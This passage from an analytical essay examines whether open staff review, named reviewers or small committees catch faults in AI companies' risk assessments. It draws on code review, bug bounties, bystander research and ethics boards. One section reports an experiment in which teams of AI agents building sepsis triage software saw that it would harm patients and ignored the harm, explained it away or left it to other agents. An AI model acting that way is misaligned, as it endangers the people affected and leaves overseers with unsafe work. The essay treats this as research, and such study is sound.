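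Components with a larger share of reviewed changes tended to have fewer bugs, but the link was statistically significant in only two of the four releases. In Qt 5.0, the model predicted at least one bug in a typical component if fewer than 60% of its changes had been reviewed, and at least two if fewer than 6% had. But 87% of the buggy components in that release had 100% coverage, as did about 90% of all components, so knowing that a component was fully reviewed barely helped predict whether it would have bugs.

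How people reviewed seemed to matter more. Among fully covered components, those with more changes approved without any discussion had more bugs in all three releases that the researchers could test. For Qt 5.0, they estimated that a component would have up to five additional bugs if at least 84% of its changes were approved only by their own authors. This effect, the largest in the study, is a reason for a company to make sure that someone other than the author reads a risk assessment properly. But because it compares having an independent reviewer with having none, it doesn't show how much a fiftieth reader would add.

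*An Empirical Study of the Impact of Modern Code Review Practices* (McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues, 2015) added the reviewers' expertise to the analysis and found that it too was linked to quality. But Krutauz, Dey and colleagues struggled to reproduce the earlier results, even with the original Qt data. Their paper, *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020), also applied the analysis to Chrome. In both projects, the apparent effect of review changed from release to release and depended heavily on which variables the researchers kept in the model. Models that left review out fitted the data as well or better. The researchers discussed the findings with McIntosh, who agreed that measures of review were unlikely to explain more than the traditional measures did.

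Many variables in a software project are related to one another, so Krutauz and colleagues used a Bayesian network, a statistical map of which variables depend directly on which others. They found no direct connection between review and later bugs. Changes that nobody discussed tended to be in files that had already had many bugs, and those files went on to have more. Components with more self-approved changes also had more reviewers and more earlier bugs, which fits the suspicion that components with problems attract more reviewers.

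Code review may still prevent faults. Both groups counted the bugs that survived review, and neither counted the ones that reviewers caught. Chrome also requires a review of every change, so there is no unreviewed code to compare against. But the replication does remove the best statistical evidence that more participation leads to fewer faults. I don't expect much better evidence from this kind of data, because nobody assigned the reviewers at random.

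### Paying strangers to look

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay people who report faults that meet stated terms. An organization publishes a list of products that outsiders may attack, the kinds of fault it will pay for and usually a scale of rewards. A security researcher who finds a fault sends a report with enough detail for the organization's engineers to reproduce it. If they succeed, the organization pays the researcher and fixes the fault. When several people report the same fault, usually only the first is paid.

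Unlike bounty hunters, employees who read a colleague's risk assessment are not paid for finding mistakes or told what would count as one, and they often have no way to prove that a mistake is real. Bounties therefore show what a large crowd can do under unusually good conditions.

Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, analysed 35 public programmes on HackerOne, a website that runs bug bounties for other organizations. The number of bugs found in a programme grew as the number of researchers to the power 1.10, so a programme with twice as many researchers had slightly more than twice as many finds. Individual researchers tended to stop finding bugs in a given programme. For every 100 who made a fifth find there, only about 28 made a tenth. When finds were counted across all programmes, about 48 of every 100 did, so researchers who moved to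 a new programme kept finding bugs.

Maillart and colleagues explain this with an older theory of software testing. Each researcher has particular skills and habits, which lead them to bugs that others would miss. After finding those, they find few more bugs however long they keep looking, because people can't easily change how they think. A newcomer with different habits finds different bugs. On this view, a company that hires the best few researchers and sends the rest away loses the bugs that the others would have found. Maillart and colleagues therefore criticize Uber for designing its bounty partly as a way to recruit a permanent group of security experts. The same objection applies to replacing a broad readership with a committee of its five best members.

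The data fit this theory but don't establish it. Maillart and colleagues couldn't see how long anyone searched, so they couldn't compare ten hours from a newcomer with ten more hours from a veteran. Some researchers may have stopped because a new programme offered easier money. The detection formula also doesn't predict that the number of bugs found will grow faster than the number of researchers. With a fixed stock of bugs, each newcomer should add less than the one before, because others will have found some of the same bugs. The programmes with the most researchers probably also had more software to search or better rewards.

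Researchers also lose interest in bug bounty programmes over time. When a programme was ten times as old, its rate of discovery had fallen to about 40% of the earlier level, even though later finds paid more on average. New programmes also drew researchers away from existing ones. A company that invites comments on every risk assessment should expect the first to get more attention than the tenth, and it will usually have no rewards it could raise to keep people interested.

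### Bounties at AI companies

AI companies use bounties mainly to find jailbreaks. These suit a bounty well because a participant can easily prove one by showing that the model gave an answer the safeguards should have blocked. Anthropic lists bounties among the methods it uses to keep checking how easily people can get past its protections against chemical and biological weapons.

One of Anthropic's published goals is to improve its internal testing until its own staff find potential jailbreaks better than all the participants in its established bounty programmes combined. Anthropic would be unlikely to set this goal if it thought its staff were already well ahead, so the goal is modest evidence that a crowd still finds things that a specialist team misses.

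The goal is also useful because, to know whether it has succeeded, Anthropic has to compare a small expert group with a large outside one on the same kind of task. It plans to give the status of this work in its risk reports. For a fair comparison, Anthropic would publish the number of people on each side, the hours they spent, and how many finds overlapped. The overlap matters most. The staff might find 90 jailbreaks and the crowd only 60, but the crowd would still be worth keeping if the staff had missed 30 of those 60.

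Even clear evidence for either side would answer only part of the question. A jailbreak shows that someone can get past a safeguard, but not how much harm would follow or whether the company should release the model anyway.

### An invited crowd of chemists

Scientific peer review is closer to reading a risk assessment, because referees have to judge an argument and often can't prove that they are right. *Crowd-based peer review can be good and fast*, a 2017 column by List, the editor-in-chief of the chemistry journal Synlett, describes the journal's trial of review by a crowd. He and an assistant recruited just over 100 qualified referees, put manuscripts on a closed website one or two at a time, and let the referees comment on the papers and on each other's comments. Conventional referees reviewed the same manuscripts in parallel.

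After ten manuscripts, List reported that the crowd took days where conventional referees took months, and that its comments were more comprehensive and at least as attentive to detail. He saw no breaches of confidentiality and no referee who dominated the discussion. This is encouraging, but ten papers is a small sample, and List was judging a method he had invented. Nobody planted errors in the papers to test which group would catch more.

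Membership of the crowd was also restricted. List did not want an open forum where anybody could comment, because he thought confidential, anonymous feedback was more candid. *How and Why Crowd Reviewing Works*, by van Gemmeren and List, describes how the journal later ran the system. An editor screens out unsuitable papers and can send very specialized ones to conventional referees instead. Members of the crowd choose which papers to comment on, and may point out a single faulty measurement and leave the rest to others. Each member has a permanent alias, so only the editor in charge knows who wrote what. That editor summarizes the comments, and another editor makes the decision.

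Letting reviewers see earlier comments reduces repetition and allows them to argue, but their judgements are then no longer independent. Van Gemmeren and List acknowledge that several reviewers sometimes simply agree with the first. They doubt that peer pressure is the reason, since reviewers don't know each other's identities and often disagree. Anonymity may remove the wish to please a colleague, but a reviewer can still stop looking for other faults after seeing a confident list of them. A company could collect comments privately for a few days before showing them to everyone. This would preserve some independence and have few drawbacks.

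Only a minority of the crowd takes part in any one review. According to *Select Crowd Review*, the publisher Thieme's description of the system, about 50 to 100 experts receive each manuscript. Synlett reports 20 to 70 comments per paper from up to 16 reviewers, compared with the usual two or three reviewers. The journal made crowd review its default in 2019 but now offers it as an option alongside traditional review.

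A surgical journal from the same publisher got a weaker response. *Experience With Select Crowd Review in Peer Review*, by Gottardi, Henning and colleagues, describes sending 24 heart surgery papers to a crowd of 45 reviewers as well as to ordinary referees. On average three people in the crowd replied, about as many as in a conventional review, and nobody replied for 3 of the papers. On the other 21, the crowd's recommendation always matched that of the ordinary referees. The crowd took 10 days, while ordinary review took up to five weeks. Two of the four researchers worked for the publisher, which developed the method.

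### What carries over to a risk assessment

Some statements in a risk assessment can be checked almost as firmly as code, such as that the test questions were not in the training data, or that someone reads the monitoring alerts at weekends. For these statements, a company could run something close to a bug bounty. It could list the factual claims on which its decision depends, ask all staff to show that any of them is false, and pay for confirmed errors. Someone outside the project team should check the reported errors, because the team has a reason to reject them.

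Other statements are judgements, such as whether the remaining risk is acceptable or whether a test in a simulated office predicts what a model will do in a real one. More readers can still help by raising considerations the authors left out, but a correct objection may look no better than the mistaken ones. For these judgements, the Synlett arrangement is a better model than the bounty, because an editor who knows the field weighs the arguments made by an invited crowd with relevant knowledge.

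The software evidence also suggests that a company should first make sure at least one competent person outside the team has the time and the duty to read the whole assessment. It should then add people whose knowledge differs from that reader's, including some who have found this kind of mistake before. Once those people are in place, opening the document to everyone else takes little extra effort and may catch an occasional fault that only one employee could have seen. But that employee has to open the document, recognize the fault and decide to report it, and the formula covers only the second step.

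## Does anyone speak up when everyone can see the problem?

An employee who finds a fault in a risk assessment still has to report it. Doing so may take an evening of writing, annoy the colleague who wrote the assessment, and give the employee a reputation for delaying launches. When two hundred other people have the same document, it is tempting to let one of them report the fault instead. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each person to feel less obliged to act when others could act too.

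This is mostly true of individuals. But a company needs to know whether anyone will report the fault, and in a large group one or two people may do so even if everyone is reluctant.

### The volunteer's dilemma

Diekmann (1985), in *Volunteer's Dilemma*, modeled the problem as a game in which a single volunteer can provide a benefit to everyone. Suppose that *n* employees have all noticed the same fault. If at least one of them reports it, everyone gains *b*, but each person who reports it loses a smaller amount *c*. If nobody reports it, everyone gets nothing.

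An employee's best choice depends on what the others do. An employee who expects a colleague to report the fault does better to stay silent and avoid *c*, while one who expects everyone else to stay silent does better to report it, because *b* − *c* is positive. Two people could agree on who will report, but two hundred who can't confer have no obvious way to choose a volunteer. The usual solution is to look for a symmetric equilibrium, where everyone stays silent with the same probability *q* and nobody could do better by changing their own probability.

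Reporting the fault brings *b* − *c* for certain. Staying silent brings *b* unless the other *n* − 1 employees all stay silent too, which happens with probability *q*ⁿ⁻¹, so on average silence is worth *b*(1 − *q*ⁿ⁻¹). In equilibrium the two options must be worth the same, since otherwise everyone would switch to the better one:

*b* − *c* = *b*(1 − *q*ⁿ⁻¹), which gives *q* = (*c*/*b*)^(1/(*n*−1)).

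The probability that all *n* employees stay silent is *q*ⁿ, or (*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n*−1)). The results below assume that *c* is a tenth of *b*.

| Employees who have noticed the fault | Chance that a given employee reports it | Chance that nobody reports it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 1% |
| 5 | 44% | 6% |
| 20 | 11% | 9% |
| 200 | 1% | 10% |

In a group of two hundred, almost everyone keeps quiet. Yet the chance of complete silence never rises above *c*/*b*, here 10%, because a large group still produces about 2.3 reports on average. *Let George Do It* compares Diekmann's game with the economist Mancur Olson's 1965 claim that larger groups are less likely to obtain even a minimal amount of anything that benefits all their members. The game supports Olson's claim, but the chance of silence rises mostly while groups are still small. It increases by about eight percentage points as a group grows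 from two people to twenty, and by only one more from twenty to two hundred.

The burden of speaking up matters much more than the number of readers. If reporting the fault were half as burdensome as it was beneficial, there would be about a 50% chance that all two hundred employees stayed silent, and that chance would fall to about 1% if the burden were a hundredth of the benefit. A company worried about silence would therefore gain more by making objections quick and painless than by cutting the list of readers. It could also let colleagues sign an objection together, which might reduce the burden on each of them.

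This analysis assumes that everyone has noticed the fault and knows that the others have too, which is reasonable for a hole in the road but not for a weak argument in a long document. It also assumes that speaking up takes everyone the same effort and that everyone benefits equally when someone does, which is not true in any real company. A biologist can write up a mistake in a laboratory result in ten minutes, while an accountant might need a week and still get it wrong. Diekmann later studied people who differ in this way in *Cooperation in an Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game* (1993). Their behaviour fitted theories in which players settle on an obvious candidate better than it fitted the kind of equilibrium derived above, although some diffusion of responsibility remained. A company can make someone the obvious candidate by naming them.

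Finally, in the game, one report is enough. At an AI company, a junior employee's objection may have no effect until several other people repeat it. If they don't, the first volunteer has made a sacrifice for nothing.

### Access without reading

People can also leave the reading to each other. Suppose a company opens a long risk assessment to all its staff, and an average of three people read it closely, however many have access. Each close reader has an independent 20% chance of noticing a particular fault. If the number of close readers follows a Poisson distribution, the chance that at least one of them notices the fault is 1 − *e*^(−0.6), or about 45%, whether the document goes to two hundred people or two thousand.

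A committee of five equally skilled people who all read the assessment as part of their job would catch the fault 67% of the time. Open review would need between five and six close readers on average to match that. A company can also use both, and if the five committee members and the three volunteers notice things independently, together they would catch the fault 82% of the time.

These numbers are invented, but they suggest that open review is more likely to fail because nobody notices a fault than because everyone who notices it stays silent. In this example, the company misses the fault 55% of the time because no close reader notices it. In the volunteer's dilemma, two hundred people who have noticed a fault all stay silent only 10% of the time. Someone who finds a subtle fault also has less reason to assume that others know about it. They may still assume that the committee considered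 the point and had a good answer, particularly if they are new.

A company can at least measure the first problem. Its document system probably records who opened the assessment and for how long, and the company could ask those people which sections they read.

### A seizure on the intercom

Research on bystanders began after the 1964 murder of Kitty Genovese in New York. Newspapers reported that 38 people had watched the attack for half an hour and that none had helped. Researchers have since questioned that account, but it prompted the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané to test why a group of witnesses might do nothing.

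In John Darley and Bibb Latané's best-known experiment, published in 1968, students sat in separate rooms and took turns talking over an intercom. One participant, actually a recorded voice, mentioned being prone to seizures and later seemed to have one. Of the students who thought they were the only listener, 85% went for help before the voice cut out. That fell to 62% when students thought one other person was listening, and to 31% when they thought four others were.

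A victim would have been about as safe with five real listeners as with one, even though each of the five was much less likely to go for help. The other listeners in the experiment were recordings too, so each student decided alone. If two real people each had a 62% chance of going for help, at least one would go about 86% of the time. With five people at 31% each, the figure is 84%.

Many later experiments found the same drop in individual helping. Fischer, Krueger and colleagues pooled them in a 2011 meta-analysis and found that the size of the drop depended on the situation. According to *Bystanders’ Intention to Intervene in a Street Harassment Scenario*, the presence of others mattered less when people thought the situation was dangerous, when a perpetrator was there, and when helping risked physical harm. *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* states the result more strongly, describing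 the effect as absent in violent or dangerous emergencies, where the presence of others can even make people more likely to step in.

Either version is encouraging for people who get into trouble in the street. The implications for an AI company are less clear, because the possible harm may be enormous but employees encounter it only by reading about it in a document. Dangerous emergencies are usually easy to recognize, whereas an employee who thinks a safeguard is too weak has to work out whether there is an emergency. They may see colleagues carrying on as usual and conclude that there isn't.

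### Fights caught on camera

Footage of real street conflicts is more encouraging than most of the laboratory work. In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied surveillance footage of 219 conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, England. Camera operators had recorded every sign of public aggression they noticed, from animated arguments to serious violence. Trained assistants counted the bystanders and noted who tried to calm things down, for example by pulling an aggressor away or comforting a victim.

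At least one bystander helped in 90.9% of the conflicts. Earlier studies based on official case files found lower rates, from 10.8% to 73.8%, probably because such files leave out many brief attempts to make peace. Each additional bystander multiplied the odds that someone would help by 1.1, so ten more bystanders would raise the chance of help from the overall 91% to about 96%.

The average conflict had about 16 bystanders, and just under four of them helped. Most bystanders did nothing, but the victim usually got help. Philpot and colleagues did not test whether each person was less willing to act in a bigger crowd. Victims could usually get help even if this were true, because a bigger crowd also adds more people who might act. The loss of willingness has a slightly larger effect in Diekmann's game, the two effects roughly cancel out in the intercom experiment, and the extra people have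 the larger effect in the street.

The study was observational, so long or dramatic fights might have attracted both onlookers and peacemakers, though the analysis allowed for how long each conflict lasted. The researchers counted everyone except the two original opponents as a bystander, so some helpers were presumably friends. Most cameras covered areas full of bars, where some people had been drinking. Still, *A golden age of behavioural social psychology?*, an overview of research using such footage, concludes that persuading bystanders to intervene is not the main problem in serious emergencies.

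Only a fairly narrow part of this carries over to open review. Everybody near a street fight can see the fight and whether anyone has stepped in. Readers of a risk assessment may not all see a fault in it, and if they comment privately, they can't see whether anyone else has raised it. Each can then imagine that the decider has already received the same objection many times. If all readers can see the comments, someone who finds a fault can check in a minute whether anyone has raised it. Any initial period of private comment should therefore end while people still have time to add what is missing.

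### Open secrets at work

Insiya Hussain, Subra Tangirala and colleagues looked for the same effect in organizations. Maryland Smith Research's *The Science of Open Secrets at Work* (2019), a summary from Hussain and Tangirala's university, describes three studies. The first surveyed 132 employees and their managers at a large electronics company. Employees were less willing to tell management about a problem when they thought their colleagues also knew about it. The other two studies, experiments with 163 undergraduates and 440 working adults, showed the same pattern.

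In all three, the result held after the researchers allowed for whether people felt safe speaking up and whether they thought it would do any good. Removing the fear of retaliation would not make people speak up if each of them thought the others would, though that fear is the obvious explanation for silence at work and may well be the bigger problem in many companies.

Like the intercom experiment, these studies measured how likely each person was to speak up. They don't show that management was less likely to hear about a problem known to fifty people than one known to two. If each of the fifty was half as willing to speak as each of the two, management would still hear more often. The finding is more troubling for problems that the whole company knows about and has got used to, such as monitoring alerts that nobody reads at weekends. A new employee may reasonably assume that management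 already knows, when sometimes nobody has told the person who could fix the problem.

A risk assessment could ask staff directly, "Which of our safeguards does everyone know doesn't work?" The question is rude, but it is harder to ignore than a general invitation to comment.

### A named reviewer at Meta

Meta tested a remedy in its everyday work. Engineers there can send a code change to a particular person for review or to a whole team. In *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation*, Rigby, Rogers and colleagues (2023) suspected that changes sent only to a team waited longer because every member expected someone else to review them.

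The researchers randomly divided 12,500 engineers into two equal groups. For one group, the system left review requests sent to a team unchanged. For the other, it randomly assigned one of the three people whom Meta's software ranked as the best reviewers for the change. Changes in the second group spent 11.6% less time in review. The assigned reviewers did not spend less time looking at each change, so they don't seem to have rushed. When one engineer objected that this would take attention away from other work, the researchers checked the changes that already had a named reviewer and found no significant delay. Meta then adopted the system for all changes sent only to a team.

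This is some of the best evidence on the subject, because the trial randomized who got a named reviewer and the participants were doing their real jobs. But it measured speed, not how many faults reviewers found. The 11.6% time saving is also modest, and most teams evidently reviewed most changes without being prompted.

The benefit could be larger for a risk assessment. At Meta, a change cannot go into the product until someone accepts it, so if everyone waits for someone else to review it, the change is delayed and its author can ask a colleague directly. A comment period usually has a closing date, and the launch goes ahead even if nobody has commented by then.

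Naming someone who doesn't know the work well would be less effective. In another of Meta's trials, the software moved reviewers with lighter workloads up its list of suggestions, and engineers often chose people who knew the code better instead. The share of changes for which the engineer chose the top suggestion fell from 30% to 20%. A company opening a risk assessment to its staff might therefore ask a particular virologist to read the virology section by Thursday, and let everyone else comment on whatever they like.

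### Nature's invitation to comment

For four months in 2006, the journal Nature let authors post their manuscripts on a public website while the ordinary referees did their work. Any scientist could leave a signed comment, but nobody in particular had the job of doing so. Nature reported that it sent 1,369 papers out for review during that time, and that authors agreed to post only 71 of them.

Thirty-three of the 71 papers got no comments. The other 38 got 92 comments in total, 49 of them on just eight papers. The website had plenty of visitors, so people were evidently looking at the papers without commenting. Nature decided not to adopt the system.

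Diffusion of responsibility is only one possible reason for the lack of comments. Scientists had little to gain from criticizing a stranger's unpublished paper, and signing the comment could make an enemy who might later review their work or grant application. Many readers may also have had nothing useful to add. Synlett's invited, anonymous crowd commented far more, but the two schemes differed in too many ways to tell which difference mattered most.

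Employees have stronger reasons to comment than Nature's readers did, since the assessment concerns their own company and perhaps their own safety, but they also have more to lose by annoying a colleague. The trial shows why page views shouldn't be counted as review. An AI company could truthfully report that a thousand employees had access to an assessment and several hundred opened it, even if it received only one or two comments on the part that mattered.

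### Teams of AI agents

No one has randomly assigned human companies to different ways of sharing responsibility for safety, but researchers can do this with AI agents (programs built on AI models that carry out tasks by themselves). *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams that used the same model, and repeated the comparison with five of Anthropic's Claude models.

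In one task, the agents had to build software that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to at most $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so no system could meet both goals on the test patients. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases the finished software caught. In a second task, the agents had to build a news recommender that would attract many views while keeping misinformation out of its top 50 articles. Again, no system could do both.

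In an ordinary team, a manager split the work into eight parts, and eight coders each built one part and could not message each other. On the sepsis task, teams using Mythos Preview, the most capable model, scored about 59 percentage points lower on safety than the same model working alone. Two other models lost about 35 points, and the remaining two lost five or less. On the news task, Mythos Preview lost three points, and the others lost between 12 and 17. A company therefore could not have predicted a team's behaviour from the model's general ability or from its results on the other task.

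Srinivasan and colleagues then changed how the teams worked, running each arrangement about 30 times per model. Reviews by other coders, dedicated reviewers or the manager did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems in the whole system. On the sepsis task, the gap also remained when every coder was told to take personal responsibility for the safety of the whole system and fix any problem it saw. A group chat helped some models but not others.

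Appointing a safety lead helped more. One of the eight coders was responsible for making sure the finished system met the safety goal and was allowed to change anyone's code. The other promising change was having the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work. The table gives the average gain in safety score over an ordinary team, in percentage points.

| Arrangement | Sepsis task | News task |
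|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Safety lead and document | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| One agent working alone | 24.1 | 12.4 |

The gains from the group chat on the sepsis task and from the safety lead on the news task could easily be due to chance. Only the lead and the document together helped fairly reliably on both tasks, and they closed only part of the gap on the news task. In another set of ten consulting assignments, some ethically dubious, an ethics lead from outside the normal chain of command raised the ethics scores of teams using an older model, Opus 4.1, above those of a single agent. Most of the other models had smaller gaps on these assignments to begin with.

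To find out why the teams did worse, the researchers had another AI model read the transcripts. It recorded whether any agent had tested the finished system on real data, seen that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Agents in ordinary teams did these things less often. Some saw the harm and ignored it, explained it away or left it to another agent. When the researchers controlled for these three behaviours, the single agent's advantage on the sepsis task shrank from 24 points to 4.

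That is good evidence that diffusion of responsibility, or something very like it, caused much of the gap on that task. It is not conclusive, because the researchers randomly assigned the arrangements but could only observe the behaviours. The model that read the transcripts also knew each run's outcome, though it had to support every finding with a quotation. On the news task, the same behaviours accounted for only about 16% of the single agent's advantage, and that result was not statistically significant.

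It is uncertain whether any of this applies to people. Developers train AI agents to follow instructions closely, so an agent assigned to write one module has a reason to leave the others alone, which is often useful. An employee may be nosier, prouder or more frightened, and has a career to think about. The agents in a team all used the same model, while colleagues differ in what they know and care about. The agents were also building separate parts of a product, whereas people reviewing a risk assessment can all read all of it.

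The experiment is still useful for choosing what to try with people. Meta's trial and the sepsis task both favour giving the job to one particular person, and the sepsis result also supports giving that person the authority to fix what they find. The experiment is also a reason to doubt that a company can solve the problem by telling everyone they are responsible.

### Safety as everyone's job at xAI

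Elon Musk's xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, comes closest to that approach among the large AI developers. In February 2026, former employees said that Musk had dismantled the company's safety department. He replied that "everyone's job is safety", according to MEXC's *Everyone's job is safety* (2026), a news item on a cryptocurrency exchange's website.

The criticism came during a wave of departures. *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Jimmy Ba, the co-founder who led research and safety efforts, announced on February 10 that he was leaving. By then half of the founding team had left. One former employee told The Verge that there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company", according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. That person added that Musk regarded safety measures as censorship and deliberately pushed for a less restricted model. *Is safety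 is ‘dead’ at xAI?* (Ha, 2026) quoted the person as saying that Musk was "actively" working to make Grok "more unhinged".

Musk described some of the departures as part of a reorganization to "improve speed of execution". xAI's job advertisement *Manager, Safety Operations* describes a flat company structure in which all employees are "expected to be hands-on". It also shows that xAI has tried to hire someone with safety in their title, though the job may involve handling harmful content rather than judging whether to release a model.

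Musk's slogan makes some sense, because a safety department could make other teams less careful, as Schuett and colleagues warned of ethics boards. Engineers who treat safety as part of their job may also prevent problems that a department would find only later. But a company can expect this of its engineers and still name someone to check their work. If it names no one, the slogan is effectively the same instruction that failed on the sepsis task.

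The accounts from xAI are weak evidence about diffusion of responsibility, though. They come mostly from a few unnamed former employees, who say the chief executive wanted fewer restrictions. A named safety lead without the power to overrule him would have made little difference. At least one employee may also have spoken up. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) describes a lawsuit in which Devin Kim, a former engineer, alleges that he repeatedly complained to his supervisors about the company's neglect of safety, and that xAI fired him in September 2025, before a presentation he planned to give its leaders on the subject.

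## How reliable are small expert committees? Evidence from research ethics boards

Naming a few experts to check a risk assessment makes clear who is responsible, but it only helps if those experts judge well. AI safety committees are too new and too private for outsiders to tell whether their members do. The closest equivalent with a long record is the research ethics board. Studies on human subjects have needed approval from these boards for about fifty years, and researchers have spent much of that time studying how the boards decide.

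### What an ethics board does

Americans call these committees institutional review boards, or IRBs. Congress made them compulsory for much federally funded research in 1974, after the press exposed the Tuskegee study. In that study, the US Public Health Service observed hundreds of African American men, some of them with syphilis, and did not offer the sick men penicillin even after it became the standard treatment.

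The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes in *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) how a research ethics board reviews a study. A researcher sends the board a protocol, which is the detailed plan of the study. The board must have at least five members from varied backgrounds, and nobody may review a study in which they have a conflicting interest. If the study poses more than minimal risk, a majority of the members must meet to discuss it, including at least one who isn't a scientist. They consider whether the researcher has kept the risks as low as possible, whether the researcher will choose participants fairly, and whether participants will know enough to give informed consent. The board can approve the study, require changes or reject it, and the researcher can't enrol anyone without its approval.

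Like an ethics board, an AI safety committee has to judge possible harms by reading a document written by someone who wants to go ahead. But the law gives an ethics board a veto, while OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can only make recommendations.

Ethics boards also work quickly. *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review* (Trace and Kolstoe, 2017) describes committees in England that have up to 18 members and consider about six studies in a four-hour monthly meeting. At about 40 minutes per study, a committee would barely have time to read the summary of a long risk report.

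### What evaluators have measured

Most evaluations of ethics boards measure what is easy to count. In 2011, Lura Abbott and Christine Grady reviewed 43 empirical studies of American boards. The studies covered how boards were organized, how long reviews took, what they cost and how much decisions varied, but did not establish how well the boards protected research participants.

GAO found much the same twelve years later. Two federal agencies oversee about 2,300 American boards, and neither had assessed whether the boards' reviews protect participants. The agencies inspect boards to see whether they follow the rules, but not often. From 2010 to 2021, the Office for Human Research Protections averaged seven inspections a year and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) averaged 133. In its formal letters to boards, the FDA most often cited inadequate minutes and missing written procedures,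 which matter but don't show whether the boards made good decisions.

The harm a board prevents is hard to measure because participants' safety also depends on the researchers, the sponsor and the hospital. The law also requires review of most risky studies, so there is no good comparison group. Federal officials once considered a central database of medical problems that participants suffered during research, which might have let them compare boards. They dropped the idea after many commenters doubted that it would be a valid measure. A board that reviews cancer trials would probably have looked worse than one that reviews sleep studies, however good its judgement.

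GAO recommended that the agencies work with experts to find better measures. The agencies held several meetings, and GAO has since marked the recommendation as implemented, although the health department adopted no new measures.

Hadley and colleagues, who interviewed practitioners about algorithm review boards, describe ethics boards as proven to make research safer. "Proven" is too strong, though the claim may well be true, since a modern board would be very unlikely to approve another Tuskegee study. None of their interviewees thought ethics boards were enough to ensure responsible use of AI. One limitation they mentioned was that the boards cover only research, and companies often don't have to use them.

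*Burdens on Research Imposed by Institutional Review Boards* found enough evidence to conclude that review boards burden researchers, but too little to estimate how large the burden is.

*A Scoping Review of Empirical Research on Research Ethics Board Membership* (Tumilty, Young and colleagues, 2025) found 38 studies but little evidence about which mix of members makes a board effective. Few of the studies concluded that boards generally lacked the expertise they needed, but many reported problems with unfamiliar or complex subjects, such as data science and new technologies. Boards can consult outside experts, but little is known about when or how they do (Serpico, Rahimzadeh and colleagues, *Institutional Review Board Use of Outside Experts*).

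Some of the studies also found that scientists and doctors dominated the discussion. Members without scientific training tended to focus on the consent form and rely on the scientists for everything else. If an AI company adds one outsider to a committee of engineers, that person could easily end up improving the wording and leaving the technical argument to engineers who may all miss the same problems.

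The scientists on ethics boards may not examine the science closely either. *Flying Blind* (Shum, Hey and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research suggesting that many boards don't systematically assess scientific merit, even though a badly designed study exposes people to risk without producing useful knowledge. An AI committee would make a similar mistake if it accepted a good test result without asking whether the test measured the right thing.

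In one of the most direct tests of boards' judgement, reported in 2009, GAO investigators invented a medical device and submitted a study of it to three independent boards, which have no ties to organizations that conduct or sponsor research. One board approved the study. Three boards are too few to estimate a failure rate, but the method is good because the investigators knew the right answer. Some policymakers worry that independent boards have a financial reason to review as many studies as possible, which is a milder version of the pressure on a committee inside an AI company.

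### Many boards, one study

Sending the same protocol to many boards shows how much the decision depends on which board makes it, but it can't show which board is right.

Gale, Hyde and Modi (2016), in *Research ethics committee decision-making in relation to an efficient neonatal trial*, sent identical applications for a planned trial on premature babies to twelve British committees. The members did not know that other committees had the same application. Some doctors stop milk feeds during a blood transfusion and others continue them, and nobody knows which is less likely to cause a serious gut disease. The trial would randomly assign babies to one practice or the other, unless their parents opted out.

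Nine committees approved the trial. The other three rejected it, all because of the opt-out consent. One called this "recruitment without consent", while another accepted that opt-out consent could be justified in some trials, but not in this one. Five of the six committees that specialized in research on children approved the trial, compared with four of the other six. This difference could easily be due to chance.

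The committees also gave conflicting advice. One wanted the researchers to rewrite the two-page information sheet to make sure it covered everything, while another found it too long and complex. But none objected to the use of electronic health records.

This trial may overstate how often committees reach different final decisions. The researchers had decided in advance to defend opt-out consent whatever the committees said. In an ordinary application, they might have added a consent form and satisfied all three committees that rejected the trial. One committee that first called the opt-out unethical changed its mind after seeing more evidence. Only 27 of the 88 invited committees were willing to take part, so the twelve may not have been typical.

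Trace and Kolstoe analysed two similar exercises by the Health Research Authority, which oversees England's committees. One used a trial of Chinese herbal medicine for recurrent urinary infections, and the other used a study of boxes for newborn babies to sleep in beside their parents. The last column of the table gives the chance that two committees picked at random from the same exercise made different decisions.

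| Study | Committees | Decisions | Chance of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding premature babies | 12 | 9 approved, 3 rejected | 41% |
| Chinese herbal medicine | 15 | 9 provisional, 6 rejected | 51% |
| Sleep boxes | 20 | 15 provisional, 5 rejected | 39% |

Two committees that each decided by tossing a coin would disagree half the time. That comparison is a little unfair to the committees in the last two rows, which knew they were taking part in an exercise and could not question the researchers. Talking to the researchers might have turned some of the rejections into provisional decisions, in which the committee wants changes or more information before it approves.

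The committees differed even more in the issues they raised. Trace and Kolstoe sorted the comments on the herbal medicine trial into 130 themes, and more than half of the committees raised only eight of them. The most thorough committee raised 37. For the sleep boxes, no committee raised more than 43 of the 87 themes. The minutes did not show why similar discussions led to different decisions.

Even the most thorough committee raised only 28% of the themes raised across all fifteen committees, so additional readers would have found many more. This supports part of the case for open review, but most of the additional points were minor, and many were about the wording of information sheets and consent forms.

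### Mistakes and reasonable disagreements

Boards can disagree without any of them being wrong. For example, a hospital's board may know that many local patients speak little English and ask for a translated consent form that another hospital doesn't need. But local knowledge doesn't explain the British results very well, because one committee's approval normally covers every site in a study. The committees may have had different values. Whether parents must actively agree before their baby joins a trial of two ordinary treatments is a moral question on which thoughtful people disagree.

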